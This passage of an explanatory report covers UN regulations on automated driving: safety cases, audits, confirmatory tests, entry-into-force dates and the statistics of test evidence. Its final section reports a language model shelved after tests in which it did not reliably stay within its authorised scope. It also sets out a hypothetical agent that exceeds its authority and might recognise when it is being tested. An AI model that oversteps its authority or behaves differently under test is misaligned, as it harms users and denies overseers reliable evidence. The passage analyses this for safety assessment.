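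Neither text lists tests that a car must pass. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The EU's existing law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already requires manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

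The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning procedures and named responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development to the end of service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes periodic independent audits of this system, internal and external. Auditors can check whether engineers investigate near-misses and retest updates, but the audits do not measure how well the car drives.

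The rules also require the manufacturer to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and to show that its simulator is credible for the purpose. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is sufficient. These requirements address the false passes that Fremont and colleagues found on the track, but neither law firm's summary mentions a maximum false-pass rate.

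The safety case has to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", in the words of the January draft. The draft also requires that the system's driving not cause a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, called the rule unachievable and asked the American regulator to base any rule on unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of later amendments, the final changes mainly concerned numbering, wording, fallback manoeuvres and data recording.

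The authority that assesses the safety case may also order confirmatory tests. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let the assessor run them in simulation and choose situations inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. These tests are better for checking the manufacturer's evidence than for measuring safety. If 20 random trips produce no failure, the probability of failure per trip could still be as high as 14%. But if a fifth of the manufacturer's reported passes were wrong, an assessor who repeated 20 of them at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong result.

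After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the cars, report serious incidents quickly and report wider trends at intervals. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports this but wants the reports to include the distance driven, because a count of crashes means little without it. The published figures on Waymo's school-bus remedy also lacked the distance driven, so it was impossible to tell from them how much the remedy had helped. The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects the first version of the rules does not address. In January 2026 a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin, so a manufacturer's safety case should cover such agents even if the rules do not yet say how.

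### When the rules take effect

Sources give different dates for when the UN rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they would enter into force in about a month. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, gave an expected date of late 2026 or early 2027. The Korea Herald carried a report by the news agency AFP in which the secretary of the responsible working party said the date would be January 2027.

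The legal notice for Regulation No. 185 supports the January date. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted and take force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. Blocking it would require objections from 13 of the 62 parties, and those that voted in June agreed unanimously.

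The notice does not apply to Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The June vote established that regulation, but the regulation binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own national process, and a party that decides it cannot incorporate the rules must give the forum its reasons in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations, though American regulators may still borrow ideas from it.

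### How much evidence is enough

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objects that the draft does not say when validation is "sufficient" or how many scenarios a safety case needs, which it believes leaves manufacturers with an endless obligation. Consumer Reports, by contrast, worries that the safety case could become a documentation exercise without an independent assessment. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough.

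Requiring a fixed number of scenarios would address the manufacturers' complaint but would not make the evidence much better. De Gelder and colleagues reached 100% coverage on one measure with motorway recordings that contained no pedestrians, and a manufacturer could meet a quota with thousands of variations on one cut-in. Without a required number, however, one authority might accept evidence that another would reject, and under the 1958 agreement the second would have to recognise the first one's approval. A manufacturer could then apply wherever the assessors were least demanding.

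The draft guidance offers some help. Under one proposal, assessors would judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, though according to a footnote no single item is enough. Under another, manufacturers would justify the number of scenarios they use to test how the car responds when it has to give up driving. Its revised text drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain their own method of comparing the car with a competent human driver, and no method would be treated as better than another. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).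 If both dates hold, authorities will be able to start approving cars several weeks before the guidance is final.

Reviewing a safety case well depends on the skill of the assessors. The Alliance claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to examine safety cases as deeply as the draft proposes. It has an interest in lighter review, but the claim is plausible, because an assessor would need to understand simulation, statistics and machine learning well enough to notice what a manufacturer had left out. The Alliance uses the claim to argue against approval before release, but it supports training more assessors at least as well.

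### Evidence chosen to confirm a conclusion

A safety case starts from the conclusion its writer wants to reach. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence. She contrasted safety cases with hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe.

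A long record without a failure can weaken the search for hazards, as it did with the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the hazard that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

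A safety case can give a false impression even when every test in it is genuine. Suppose a developer uses 12 search methods to test an autonomous shuttle, and one finds failures. The developer decides that this method used unrealistic pedestrians and reports only the other 11 in the safety case. An assessor can guard against this by asking for a list of all the searches, including abandoned ones, and for the failure criteria as they stood before testing began.

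Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a more general remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Anyone who reviews the case can attach a defeater, a specific reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the shuttle, a reviewer might write: "The search never placed a child behind the van, and the lidar may not detect anyone under a metre tall in time." The developer must then refute the doubt with evidence, change the shuttle or the argument, or openly accept the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. The defeater and the answer stay in the record, so later reviewers can see what the developer considered.

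Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss compares how probable the evidence would be in each case:

log [*P*(evidence | claim true) / *P*(evidence | claim false)]

If a search gives no false alarms, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 10 when the search's power is 90%. When the power is 10%, the ratio is only about 1.1, and its logarithm is close to zero.

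The method makes it harder to ignore doubts that someone has raised, but it doesn't help find doubts nobody has thought of. Its value also depends on who is allowed to raise doubts, because developers may write defeaters they already know how to answer. The record is more convincing if independent reviewers contributed and some of their objections led to changes. A long list of refuted defeaters with no changes to the vehicle would suggest that the reviewers were unusually lenient or that the developer chose the objections.

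### A failed test in a release decision

A safety case needs all of its essential claims to hold, so one bad test result can be enough to stop a release, but justifying a release takes more than one good result. For example, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its language model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for that October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

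A hypothetical example shows why failures can refute a safety claim with far fewer tests than passes need to support it. Suppose a developer requires an agent to exceed its authority in no more than one task in 1,000, and tests it on 100 tasks drawn at random from normal use. If the agent oversteps in five of them, the claim is almost certainly false, because an agent that met the requirement would overstep that often in fewer than one in ten million such tests. If it oversteps in none, its true rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/*n* rule, which is 30 times the limit. To support the claim, the developer would need about 3,000 tasks with no overstepping and some evidence that the agent had not recognised them as tests.

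A failing result can be wrong. The program that judges the runs may have a bug, or the agent's instructions may have been unclear about what it was allowed to do. The developer can investigate before release, and if the failure was spurious, the main harm is a delay. Releasing the system because of a mistaken pass exposes users and bystanders to the fault until someone notices it.
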